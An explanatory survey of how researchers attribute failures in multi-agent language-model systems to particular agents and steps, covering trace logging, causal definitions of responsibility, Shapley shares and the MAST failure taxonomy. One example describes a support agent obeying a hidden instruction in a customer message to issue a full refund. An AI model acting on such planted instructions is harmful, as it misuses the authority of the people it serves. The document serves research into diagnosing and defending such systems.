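# Attributing failures to individual agents in multi-agent language-model systems

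## What is a multi-agent language-model system, and what does it leave behind when it fails?

A multi-agent language-model system is software in which several AI agents work together on one task. Each agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with a role, written instructions and usually some tools, for instance a web browser or a program that runs code. One agent might search the web while another does the arithmetic and another checks the result. If the final answer is wrong, someone has to find out which agent caused the failure and at what point in the run, a task researchers call failure attribution. Developers have mostly done this by reading the logs themselves. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented it as a research problem of its own and asked whether language models could read the logs instead.

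### How the agents divide the work

A language model can draw only on its training and on the text currently in front of it, called its context. *Building multi-agent systems*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines a multi-agent system as several instances of a language model (the agents) that run with separate contexts and are coordinated by ordinary code. In the guide's example, a customer-support agent needs to know about an order. A second agent reads the full order history, which may run to more than 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and sends back a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. The support agent can then concentrate on the customer's technical problem, but it never sees anything the summary left out.

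A handoff is a message, like that summary, by which one agent passes work or results to another. Anthropic likens a long series of handoffs to the telephone game, in which a message loses something each time someone repeats it. In one of its experiments, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Teams typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, and Anthropic advises developers to start with one agent. In the company's experience, a team is worth using when side tasks would clutter a single context, when several searches can run at once, or when one agent would have too many tools to choose from.

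In the systems that matter here, an orchestrator, which can be an agent or a program, divides the task, assigns the parts and chooses who acts next. Zhang and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at a time. They write a run as an alternating sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, in which each action belongs to the agent whose turn it was. A step is one turn by one agent, and steps are numbered in the order they happened. Under this assumption, an agent's name and a step number are enough to identify any mistake in a run. The assumption does not fit systems whose agents work in parallel, as research agents often do, because their steps have no single order until whoever keeps the log imposes one.

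Even when agents take turns, the numbering of steps depends on the log. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined Who&When, a collection of failed runs published by Zhang and colleagues. For one system, they found step counts of almost 80, although its average run called a language model only 28.8 times. The log had split each choice of the next speaker into several steps.

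### Two systems and two sets of questions

That system was Magentic-One, which Microsoft released in 2024. Much of the research on failure attribution relies on its runs and on those of another system, CaptainAgent.

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a fixed team of five agents. An Orchestrator directs a WebSurfer, which operates a browser, a FileSurfer, which reads documents, a Coder, which writes programs, and a ComputerTerminal, which runs them. The ComputerTerminal contains no language model, so an "agent" in a trace may be ordinary software. The Orchestrator begins with a task ledger, a working document that holds known facts, facts to look up, guesses and a plan. Before each turn it fills in a second document, the progress ledger, by answering five questions: whether the task is complete, whether the team is going in circles, whether it is making progress,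 who should act next, and what that agent should do. Once a counter of stalled turns passes two, the Orchestrator considers what may have gone wrong, revises the plan and starts again, and all the agents clear their contexts. An agent late in the run may therefore have no record of what it found early on, unless the Orchestrator passes it back.

CaptainAgent, described by Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Adaptive In-conversation Team Building for Language Model Agents*, assembles teams as it works instead of keeping a standing one. It picks out a subtask, lists the roles it needs, and searches a library for agents whose descriptions match. If none fits, it writes a new agent. The team then works in its own conversation, with a language model choosing the next speaker. At the end, another model, the reflector, reports the result and any disputes to CaptainAgent, which either finishes or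 tries again with a different team or different instructions. The members can read each other's messages but not the main conversation between CaptainAgent and the user, so if CaptainAgent leaves a condition out of the subtask, the members can't look it up. Zhang and colleagues count every team that CaptainAgent assembles as a separate system, so Who&When covers 127 systems, all but one of them CaptainAgent teams.

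Researchers usually give both systems questions from the same two sets. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions that are simple in concept but take several steps to answer, such as how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial. People answered 92% of them correctly, and GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered 15%. *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) has 214 tasks on the open web that take a person at least several minutes, such as finding which supermarkets within two blocks of Lincoln Park in Chicago sell ready-to-eat salad for under $15. The best accuracy at the time was about 26%.

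GAIA is now largely solved. The best test result on its official leaderboard, from June 2026, is 93.36%. AssistantBench has no comparably recent figure. Its top score on *HAL*, Princeton University's leaderboard for agents, is 38.8%, but that comes from an April 2025 model, and the Princeton team has paused adding new models. The age of the models matters for attribution too, because the CaptainAgent teams in Who&When ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A current system would get many of the same questions right and presumably fail at other things.

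### What a trace records

A failed run leaves behind a wrong answer and, if someone set up logging, a trace, which records the run's steps in order. The simplest trace looks like a meeting transcript, with each agent's name followed by what it wrote.

Such a transcript omits the input each agent received. Chen and colleagues built a fuller record for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They placed a small program between the agents and the language model that copied every request and response without changing the agents. For each step, the record holds the agent's name, its complete input, its output and any tool call with its result. For the whole run, it holds the user's task, all the agents' role instructions and tools, and the system's code.

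In an example from the same paper, a team is planning a three-day trip to Walt Disney World, and the search agent looks into tickets at step 3. Its output reads, in full, "Searching ticket types and pricing." The tool result states that a standard ticket allows one park per day and a more flexible type allows several. A trace containing only outputs would omit this information. If the final plan then included two parks in one day on standard tickets, a reader of that trace could not tell whether the search agent had seen the rule and overlooked it or had never seen it.

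According to Zhang and colleagues, the Who&When records of the CaptainAgent teams include the agents' instructions and tools as well as their outputs, so Chen and colleagues' description of the dataset as a collection of output-only traces is a little too strong. But none of the records include the exact input to each step. This matters because a person reading a whole transcript has seen more than any of the agents did. For example, the agent that acted at step 20 may never have received the user's question, which the reader has seen. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer cannot reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone.

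Logs from working products may contain even less. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does as it runs. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which is still in development, lists what a program should store when it calls an agent. The program should record the agent's name and the model whenever they are available, and recording the numbers of input and output tokens is recommended. The instructions and input messages are "Opt-In", as are the output messages under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers calls to a model. A developer who opts in to nothing can end up with a record of which agent ran and how much text it read and wrote, but none of the text itself. Leaving the text out can be reasonable because, as Chen and colleagues point out, full traces can expose private information and a company's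 own methods. But developers have to choose what to store before a run fails, and anyone who investigates the failure later can use only what was stored.

### Why a wrong answer does not show what to repair

GAIA's scoring program compares a system's final answer with the correct one and doesn't examine how the system reached its answer. This is a good way to rank systems, but it doesn't much help a developer who wants to fix one.

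Fourney and colleagues use a GAIA question as an example: of the US cities where presidents were born, which two are the farthest apart from west to east, in alphabetical order? A team has to find the birthplaces, look up their coordinates, pick out the two extremes and put the names in order. If the answer is wrong, the WebSurfer may have missed a president, the Coder may have sorted the longitudes incorrectly, or the Orchestrator may have dropped the request for alphabetical order. Better search instructions would fix only the first of these faults. The team may also have found nothing useful. When Magentic-One runs out of attempts, its Orchestrator can submit an educated guess, and a wrong guess gets the same mark as a wrong answer from careful research.

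Some benchmarks check a run against a list of requirements instead of a single answer. This more detailed scoring helps somewhat, but Zhang and colleagues object that it gives developers more numbers and still leaves them to work out which component needs improvement.

Removing or replacing an agent can show how much the team relies on it over many questions, but not which agent caused a particular run to fail. When Fourney and colleagues ran such tests on GAIA's public questions, performance fell by 31% with the Orchestrator replaced by a simple one that only picked the next speaker, and by between 21% and 39% with one of the other agents removed. They also found agents doing each other's jobs, so a list of roles is an unreliable guide to who did what. On one task that required running code, with both the Coder and the ComputerTerminal removed, the FileSurfer read the code and predicted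 its result.

To find out why a single run failed, then, the developer has to read its trace. Fourney and colleagues found this slow and laborious because Magentic-One's logs are long, so they had GPT-4o write a post-mortem of each run. They also note that successful runs can contain poor decisions. A mistake in a failed run's trace is therefore not necessarily the reason the run failed.

### An example: the museum

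The following case is invented, and small enough to keep in mind. A user asks a team of agents how many visitors a museum had per member of staff in financial year 2019, and mentions that the museum has 300 staff. The museum had 1,200,000 visitors in the calendar year and 1,050,000 in the financial year. The right answer is therefore 1,050,000 / 300 = 3,500. The run goes like this:

| Step | Agent | What the agent has before it | What the agent does |
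|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | The user's question, including "financial year 2019" and the 300 staff | Asks the Searcher for "visitors in 2019" |
| 2 | Searcher | The request for "visitors in 2019", and two figures: 1,200,000 (calendar year) and 1,050,000 (financial year) | Reports 1,200,000 and does not mention the other figure |
| 3 | Calculator | 1,200,000 visitors and 300 staff | Divides and gets 4,000 |
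| 4 | Checker | The calculation, and a role that consists of checking the calculation | Approves |
| 5 | Orchestrator | The approved result | Submits 4,000 |

An output-only trace would contain the last column and might include the user's question. A reader could notice from these that "financial" had disappeared at step 1, but could not tell that the Searcher had access to the correct figure at step 2. The full trace shows both facts, and also confirms that 1,200,000 is a true figure for 2019 and that the division is correct. The answer is still wrong, and the task is to identify which agent, and which of its steps, caused the failure.

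## What makes one agent and one step responsible for a failure?

At least three steps in the museum run could plausibly be blamed for the failure: the Orchestrator's request, the Searcher's report and the Checker's approval. Researchers have defined responsibility in several ways that don't always lead to the same step. Most definitions start from the idea that a step caused the failure if the run would have succeeded had that step gone differently.

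### The earliest correction that saves the run

The most widely used definition comes from Zhang and colleagues. Let τ be the recorded run and Z(τ) its outcome, with Z(τ) = 1 for failure and Z(τ) = 0 for success. A mistake is a pair (i, t): agent i acted wrongly at step t. Now replace that action with a correct one, keep all the earlier steps, and let the later ones change in response. Call the new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if the correction turns failure into success:

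Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0.

If a run contains several mistakes with Δ = 1, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest and hold its agent and step responsible.

In the museum run, the Orchestrator should have asked for "visitors in financial year 2019" at step 1. The Searcher would then have reported 1,050,000, and the Calculator would have got 3,500. Step 2 may also be decisive, since the run would have succeeded if the Searcher had sent the financial-year figure. The Orchestrator is responsible because step 1 comes first.

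The definition is ambiguous about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". This could mean that the other agents react to the corrected message and still make whatever errors they would make. It could also mean that everything after the correction goes right, in which case nearly any early mistake is decisive, including one that the team later repaired. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the definition but has the later execution follow from the correction, which fits the first reading better.

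Choosing the earliest decisive mistake is a convention, and a practical reason for it is that fixing that mistake may prevent later ones. But Zhang and colleagues also say their annotators picked out the most severe mistakes, which need not be the earliest decisive ones, and they admit that severity can be subjective.

### When failure becomes inevitable

Chen and colleagues define the responsible step as the earliest one at which failure is inevitable, meaning that every feasible continuation from there fails. An early mistake that a later agent could still catch therefore does not count as the responsible step. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later has the job of detecting such inventions, the verifier is responsible for missing it.

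In the museum run, the responsible step depends on the Checker's role. Its role was to check the calculation, which was correct, so step 1 is responsible. If its role had included comparing the figures with the user's question, step 4 would be responsible. The Checker would also have needed to see the question, which it did not.

Taken literally, the formal definition gives a stranger answer, that step 5 is to blame. The Orchestrator still had the user's question at that step and could have noticed the missing condition and ordered another search, so success was possible until it submitted 4,000. Chen and colleagues avoid this answer by counting a recovery only when some agent had explicit responsibility for it. That is sensible, but it makes the answer depend on how carefully someone wrote the role descriptions.

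### Errors that agents inherit

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of long failed runs, uses a different rule for missed checks. It defines the root cause as the earliest recorded step that introduced a decisive error that remained unrepaired at the end of the run. A verifier that misses the error may help explain the failure, but the root cause is always the step that introduced the error.

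They add a rule for handoffs. If an instruction already contains the error and the recipient carries it out, the instruction is the root cause. The recipient's step is the root cause only if it departs from the instruction or adds a new error. In the museum run, the Searcher did what the Orchestrator asked, so the root cause is step 1. If the request had included "financial year" and the Searcher had still sent the calendar-year figure, the root cause would be step 2.

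Two of their cases illustrate the rule. In a software run, the handoff at step 27 included a request for a new parser but omitted the need to connect it to an existing function. The annotators attributed the failure to the handoff, whose omission was much like the museum Orchestrator's. In a travel-planning run, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. Later checks corrected a separate budget error but not the lodging total, and the annotators attributed the failure to the step that had recorded the prices. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a different agent could be responsible for the same failure if checking the lodging costs was explicitly that agent's job.

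### More than one defensible answer

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rejects the assumption that each failed run has one correct label. It defines the answer as a set of pairs, each containing a step and the reason for blaming it, and the number of pairs varies from run to run. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, ranks steps by the share of annotators who marked them as inducing the failure.

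They trace the differences to people's ideas of a correct run. In their example, one analyst expects the team to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so only the first sees writing code first as a mistake. In the museum run, one analyst might blame the Orchestrator for losing a condition, while another might think that anyone who finds two figures for "2019" should report both. A third might expect a Checker to check more than the division. Expert annotators often disagree in this way.

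Allowing several answers is more honest than forcing a choice, and the ranking gives a developer somewhere to start. But agreement among annotators doesn't show that a step caused the failure. They could all mark a glaring mistake even if correcting it would have left the final answer wrong. A developer given a set of steps also still doesn't know which single change would have been enough to correct the answer.

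### When the agents act partly at random

The definitions so far treat the corrected run as having one outcome. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same agent with the same input may act differently next time. If a corrected step 1 leads to success in seven continuations out of ten, Δ is 1 in those seven and 0 in the other three. The definition therefore needs either a threshold or a way to treat a step's effect as a matter of degree.

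*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) takes the second approach. The method keeps the steps before step k fixed, has the same model choose its action at step k again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times. The effect of step k is the resulting change in the probability of a bad outcome. Measuring this effect requires rerunning the system, but the definition is useful even when that is impossible.

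Redrawing an early step also redraws every step after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter because the step that did matter is redrawn too. Shah therefore places the cause at the point of commitment, the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The decision is the cause, because issuing the refund only carries it out.

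We can illustrate the effect on the museum run with invented probabilities. Suppose that the Orchestrator drops "financial" in 20% of runs and that nothing else goes wrong. In 10% of those runs, the Searcher mentions both figures and the team finds the right answer.

| Step | Chance of failure if the run restarts here | Effect | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Orchestrator's request | 18% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
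| 2. Searcher's report | 90% | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3. Calculator's division | 100% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 4. Checker's approval | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Orchestrator's submission | 100% | 0 | 0.21 |

Step 1 has by far the largest effect, but step 2 is the point of commitment, because a new attempt there still rescues one run in ten. With only a handful of re-runs, an effect of 0.10 would be hard to tell from zero, and the rule would probably select step 1 instead. Redrawing also misses errors that an agent makes consistently. If the Orchestrator dropped "financial" every time, redrawing step 1 would change nothing, although a corrected request would save the run. Shah's software has a separate operation that forces a chosen action, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues have in mind.

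### Dividing the effect between steps

The last column of the table uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Write v(S) for the probability of failure when the steps in a set S stay exactly as they were and the agents redo the others. The share of step i is

φᵢ = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!,

where n is the number of steps and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. In words, fix the steps one at a time in every possible order, note how much the risk of failure rises when it is step i's turn, and take the average.

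Shapley shares are meant for steps that do harm together. Shah tests the method on a simulated run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. A redrawn step goes wrong with probability 0.3, so the risk of failure is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 when both steps are redrawn, 0.3 when one is held wrong, and 1 when both are. Holding a step wrong raises the risk by 0.21 if the other is still redrawn and by 0.70 if the other is already held wrong, an average of 0.455. The two shares add up to 0.91, the difference between 0.09 and 1. Shah's program estimated the shares at 0.44 and 0.45. Testing each step only with the other held wrong would have given each 0.70, for a total of 1.40, more than the 0.91 to be divided.

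This method suits the museum run less well. Holding the Searcher's report fixed means the Searcher sends 1,200,000 even in runs where the Orchestrator asks for the financial year. The Searcher's message is then enough to make the answer wrong, and so are the Calculator's result and the final submission if they are held fixed. Each of these three steps gets a slightly larger share of the blame than step 1, where the error began. Such shares work when steps go wrong independently, but in a chain of handoffs, the agents that passed the error along also get a share.

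Another approach follows the effects of a correction through the agents that respond to it. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulate a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient who does not recover. They estimate that the treatment would have succeeded with 82% probability if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a drug that raises blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. About 46% of this effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the other 54% comes from changes in the patient's condition. Shapley values divide the 46% between the clinician and the AI. These figures depend on assumptions about unobserved randomness, because causal models that fit the same records equally well can imply different outcomes for the action not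 taken.

### Two errors, either of which is enough

Philosophers and lawyers have long studied these problems. Under the but-for test in law, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, illustrates the test's best-known weakness with a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

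The same can happen to the museum team. Suppose the Calculator also misreads 300 staff as 200, and the answer comes out as 6,000. Correcting only the request gives 5,250, and correcting only the staff number gives 4,000, so neither correction produces the right answer, 3,500. If later agents still make their mistakes after a correction, this run has no decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' definition. If everything after the correction goes right, the decisive error is at step 1.

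Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl fixed the test by allowing other facts to vary. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some other set of circumstances, with restrictions to exclude circumstances that create a false dependence. If nobody had dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. The match is a cause by the same argument.

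Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), turned this into a number. If an event is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event alone. If it isn't a cause, the degree is 0. Their example is an election. When a candidate wins 6–5, a change in any one winning vote reverses the result, so k = 0 and each of the six voters has responsibility 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes have to change first, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

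The same applies when three agents vote and a majority approves a wrong answer. If the vote was 2–1, each approver has responsibility 1. If it was 3–0, one vote has to change before any other single vote can decide the outcome, so each approver has responsibility 1/2. Unlike Shapley shares, these degrees don't add up to a fixed total. In the museum run with two errors, the Orchestrator's request and the Calculator's misreading each have responsibility 1/2, which seems fair.

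The but-for test also goes wrong when one cause takes effect before another that would have had the same result. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her throw fails the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. The analysis works only if the model includes which rock hit the bottle. Similarly, when two agents supply wrong figures, the log has to show whose figure the team used.

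### Runs that no single correction saves

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a fallback for failures that several errors produce together. If no single correction recovers the right answer, it selects the one that reduces the failure most. This requires a way to measure how badly a run failed. If the measure is distance from the right answer, 3,500, correcting the Calculator's misreading is better because it gives 4,000, while the other correction gives 5,250. GAIA marks answers only as right or wrong, so both results are equally wrong and the fallback gives no basis for choosing between them.

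Sometimes even many corrections wouldn't fix a failure, for example when the team has no tool that can open the necessary file. Chen and colleagues found that many failures came from problems in the design of the whole system, so a correction might not lead to success. When they re-run a trace from a suspected step, they therefore check whether the next three steps improve and ignore the final answer. They describe this as a test of local responsibility, which is a weaker claim than Zhang and colleagues' definition makes.

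### Corrections that supply the answer

Every definition based on correction needs a limit on what the correct action may contain. Without one, an investigator could make the run succeed by replacing the Orchestrator's first message with "the answer is 3,500, submit it". A similar message would fix almost any failed run, so the first step would nearly always be decisive.

In *DeFA* (2026), a language model picks the decisive step. For each candidate step, the model must judge whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point, and then whether the run would have succeeded from the corrected state. In the museum run, the Orchestrator had the user's question and could have passed on all of it. The Searcher had both figures and could have reported both. The Calculator could not have reached 3,500, because no agent had given it the second figure.

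A correction's feasibility is hard to assess from a trace that omits the agents' inputs, and most judges cannot test the correction. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step much as Zhang and colleagues do, but acknowledges that its judge never carries out the ideal correction. The judge estimates from the log what would have happened, so its answer depends on which correction it assumes.

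### Failures to act

Many of the mistakes in the museum run were omissions. The Searcher didn't mention the second figure, the Calculator didn't ask which year the user meant, and the Checker didn't compare the figures with the question. Doing any one of these things might have prevented the wrong answer. If every missed chance to prevent a failure counts as a cause, the failure has far too many causes.

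Halpern discusses a patient who stays ill because a doctor forgot to treat him. Any of the hospital's 100 doctors could have given him the medicine, but it would be odd to say that all 100 caused his illness. Halpern solves this by adding a ranking of what is normal. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and not other doctors' patients, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause. What is normal may depend on frequency, convention or moral rules. For agents, the natural standard is their instructions. In Chen and colleagues' rule about verifiers, the verifier corresponds to the assigned doctor.

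This also helps to explain why careful people disagree. In Halpern's theory, an event is a cause only relative to a model of the situation, and disputes about causes are often disputes about the model. The analysts in the study by In and colleagues have different ideas of a correct run, so they are in effect using different models.

An agent can also fail by giving up. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied simulated customer-service runs and separated harmful actions, which put the goal out of reach, from omissions, in which the agent stops while the goal is still reachable. Only harmful actions have a decisive step. For omissions, they label by convention the point where the agent gave up, either the handoff to a human or the last use of a tool. Most of their failed runs were omissions, so most of the labels mark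 where the run stopped, which is not necessarily where it went wrong.

### Causing a failure and being at fault for it

An agent can cause a failure without having done anything wrong. Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which they define as the agent's expected responsibility given what it knew before it acted. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing it has a fatal side effect may be fully responsible for the death but hardly to blame. Chockler and Halpern add that what a person should have known often matters more than what they did know.

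By this standard the museum Orchestrator is clearly at fault, because its input included the words "financial year 2019". The Calculator contributed to the wrong answer but had no reason to doubt the visitor figure. The Searcher is in between. If it should have assigned a one-in-four chance to the user meaning the financial year, its degree of blame for reporting only the other figure is about 1/4. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and so do not settle moral questions. For a language-model agent, "at fault" can mean only that it did not do what its instructions required, given its input.

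Some researchers assign blame for a team's performance over many runs. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) measure the gap between the best average result the agents could achieve together and the one they do achieve. The simplest method blames each agent for the improvement it could make alone. With two agents, the total blame is zero if both would have to change together to improve the result, and twice the gap if either could close it alone. Shapley shares always add up to the gap, but an agent's share can rise after its behaviour improves, which is a poor incentive. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic propose a method that avoids this but leaves part of the gap unexplained. They also want uncertainty about the agents' behaviour never to increase an agent's blame, which is a good principle when the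 log is incomplete. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) analyses events in a single run instead of averages, using a definition of actual cause made for agents that act in sequence.

Researchers studying language-model teams mostly look for one responsible agent and one step, and assume that the agent is whoever acted at that step. Zhang, Feng and colleagues instead record the responsible role and the root step separately, and the role need not be the one that produced the step. Correcting the role and correcting the step can require different work from a developer. In the museum example, the Orchestrator is at fault, but the easiest repair may be to tell the blameless Calculator to ask which year a figure covers.

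## What kinds of failure do multi-agent runs show?

People who disagree about which step caused a failure can often agree on what went wrong, for example that an agent dropped a condition or that nobody checked the result. A taxonomy gives such mistakes common names, so that developers can count them and compare systems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang et al., 2025) introduced the standard taxonomy for teams of agents, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

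### How researchers built MAST

Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory, a social-science method in which researchers derive categories from their material instead of starting with a list. Six expert annotators read 150 traces, many of them thousands of lines long, noting whatever seemed to go wrong and grouping similar problems. Annotators then labelled the same traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions before trying again.

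An early workshop version of the taxonomy, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 kinds of failure in four categories, based on five systems and four annotators. The published taxonomy has 14 kinds, which Cemri and colleagues call failure modes, in three categories.

By the end, the annotators' agreement was 0.88 on a measure called Cohen's kappa. Simple percentages make agreement on rare failures look better than it is. If two annotators each marked a failure mode in a random 10% of runs, they would agree about 82% of the runs, mostly because both had left the mode unmarked. Kappa corrects for this:

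κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. A score of 0.88 is high, but the annotators had spent several rounds settling the definitions among themselves. People who know only the written definitions might agree less.

To label more traces than people could read, Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions and some worked examples to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model agreed with the experts on 94% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.77, which means chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. It found 77% of the failure modes that the experts had marked, and 83% of the labels it assigned were correct. Cemri and colleagues then used it to label 1,642 traces from seven systems, including Magentic-One.

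### The fourteen failure modes

The shares below come from the third version of the paper. They add up to about 100%, so each is a share of all labels assigned, not the share of runs with that failure.

| Failure mode | Meaning | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | | **44.2%** |
| Disobey task specification | The agents break a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
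| Step repetition | The agents needlessly redo finished work | 15.7% |
| Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | The agents do not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **32.3%** |
| Conversation reset | The dialogue starts over for no good reason | 2.2% |
| Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
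| Task derailment | The agents drift away from the goal | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something important that it knows | 0.85% |
| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes another | 13.2% |
| **Task verification** | | **23.5%** |
| Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 6.2% |
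| No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check leaves something out | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | An agent checks the result but gets the check wrong | 9.1% |

Some of the clearest examples come from ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. A user asked it for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4". The agents disobeyed this task specification by producing a game in which players type the coordinates of the starting and finishing squares. In other ChatDev runs, the chief product officer disobeyed its role specification by making decisions that belonged to the chief executive.

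A chess program from ChatDev also illustrates incomplete verification. The reviewing agents checked that the code compiled but did not test it against the rules of chess, so errors appeared only when someone played. Another failure is unawareness of termination conditions. In a mathematics run on AG2, a general framework for building agent teams, one agent had solved the problem, but the other kept telling it to continue.

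In a clear example of information withholding, a supervisor asked a phone agent to log in to an account and supplied an email address as the username. The phone agent learned from the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it did not tell the supervisor. It tried the email address, the login failed, and the supervisor did not ask why. Further attempts failed in the same way. The exchange shows two failure modes, since the phone agent withheld information and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification.

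The category names suggest causes that the labels don't establish. Step repetition is in the system-design category, for instance, but a weak model can repeat itself in a well-designed team. Reasoning–action mismatch accounts for about two-fifths of the labels under inter-agent misalignment, yet an agent working alone can also plan one thing and do another. So the category's 32.3% doesn't measure how often communication between agents breaks down.

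### How far to trust the frequencies

Earlier versions of the paper gave different figures. In the second version, the three categories accounted for 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% of the labels, and the first category was called "specification issues". Failure to ask for clarification accounted for 11.7% in that version and 6.8% in the third. A quoted MAST percentage is therefore ambiguous unless the version is given.

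The figures also depend on the choice of systems. Step repetition was a particular problem for OpenManus, a general-purpose assistant, while premature termination was common in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps. A collection with more AppWorld runs would have shown more premature termination. Most of the models are from GPT-4o's generation, and current models may well have a different mix of problems.

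The shares of the rarest modes are the least certain. About one in six of o1's labels was wrong in the comparison with experts, so false alarms could make up much of a mode with a share below 1%. Information withholding could equally be undercounted, because an annotator can recognise it only if the trace shows what the agent knew, and many traces omit the agents' inputs.

Even careful annotation misses some failures. *MASIF* (2026) studies implicit failures, which are errors during a run that may not show up in its final result. It used a language model as the main annotator for 1,828 traces, 1,048 of them from the MAST collection. Two people then audited 45 of the traces and found 21 more failures, spread across 11 traces. Both people independently found only five of the 21, so the audit probably missed some too.

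Other models do not reliably reproduce detailed failure labels. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), off-the-shelf models sometimes recognised broad categories in transcripts of debates between agents but did badly on the finer ones. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that several judges disagreed about the type of failure even when given the same inputs and definitions, although they saw only the team's final response and the correct answer.

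### Failures outside the list

MAST describes what agents do, but a run can also fail because of the software around them. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 1,196 failures from public discussions and code changes in 229 GitHub projects and sorted them into 65 types. About 63% of the failures belonged to types with no equivalent in MAST, many of them problems with tools, connections to outside services or infrastructure. They inspected 50 of the failures individually and judged that MAST could not describe 39 of them.

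This gap exists partly because Li and colleagues included single-agent systems, and because developers are more likely to report a broken connection on GitHub than a poor conversation between two agents. Each of the 14 MAST modes matches at least one of the 65 types, and MAST divides coordination failures more finely.

Their taxonomy also labels whether a failure came from an agent, from something outside the agents, or from both. Suppose an agent keeps calling a tool and getting errors. The agent is at fault if it is ignoring an error message that explains the problem, but no agent is at fault if the request is valid and the service has changed or gone offline. An investigator who has to blame an agent will get the second case wrong. The distinction is not always easy to draw, though. Two people who independently labelled 150 of the GitHub failures reached a kappa of 0.71 on it, and 0.65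 on the exact type of failure.

A single list of failure types may never suit every system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes AdaMAST, which uses language models to derive a separate taxonomy for each system from its traces. The method accepts a taxonomy only if independent annotators apply it consistently to traces that weren't used to create it. On TRAIL, a benchmark of agent traces, the resulting categories recovered experts' labels better than the benchmark's own hand-written categories. A developer repairing one system may prefer a taxonomy made for it, but systems with different taxonomies are harder to compare.

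### When the agents work for different owners

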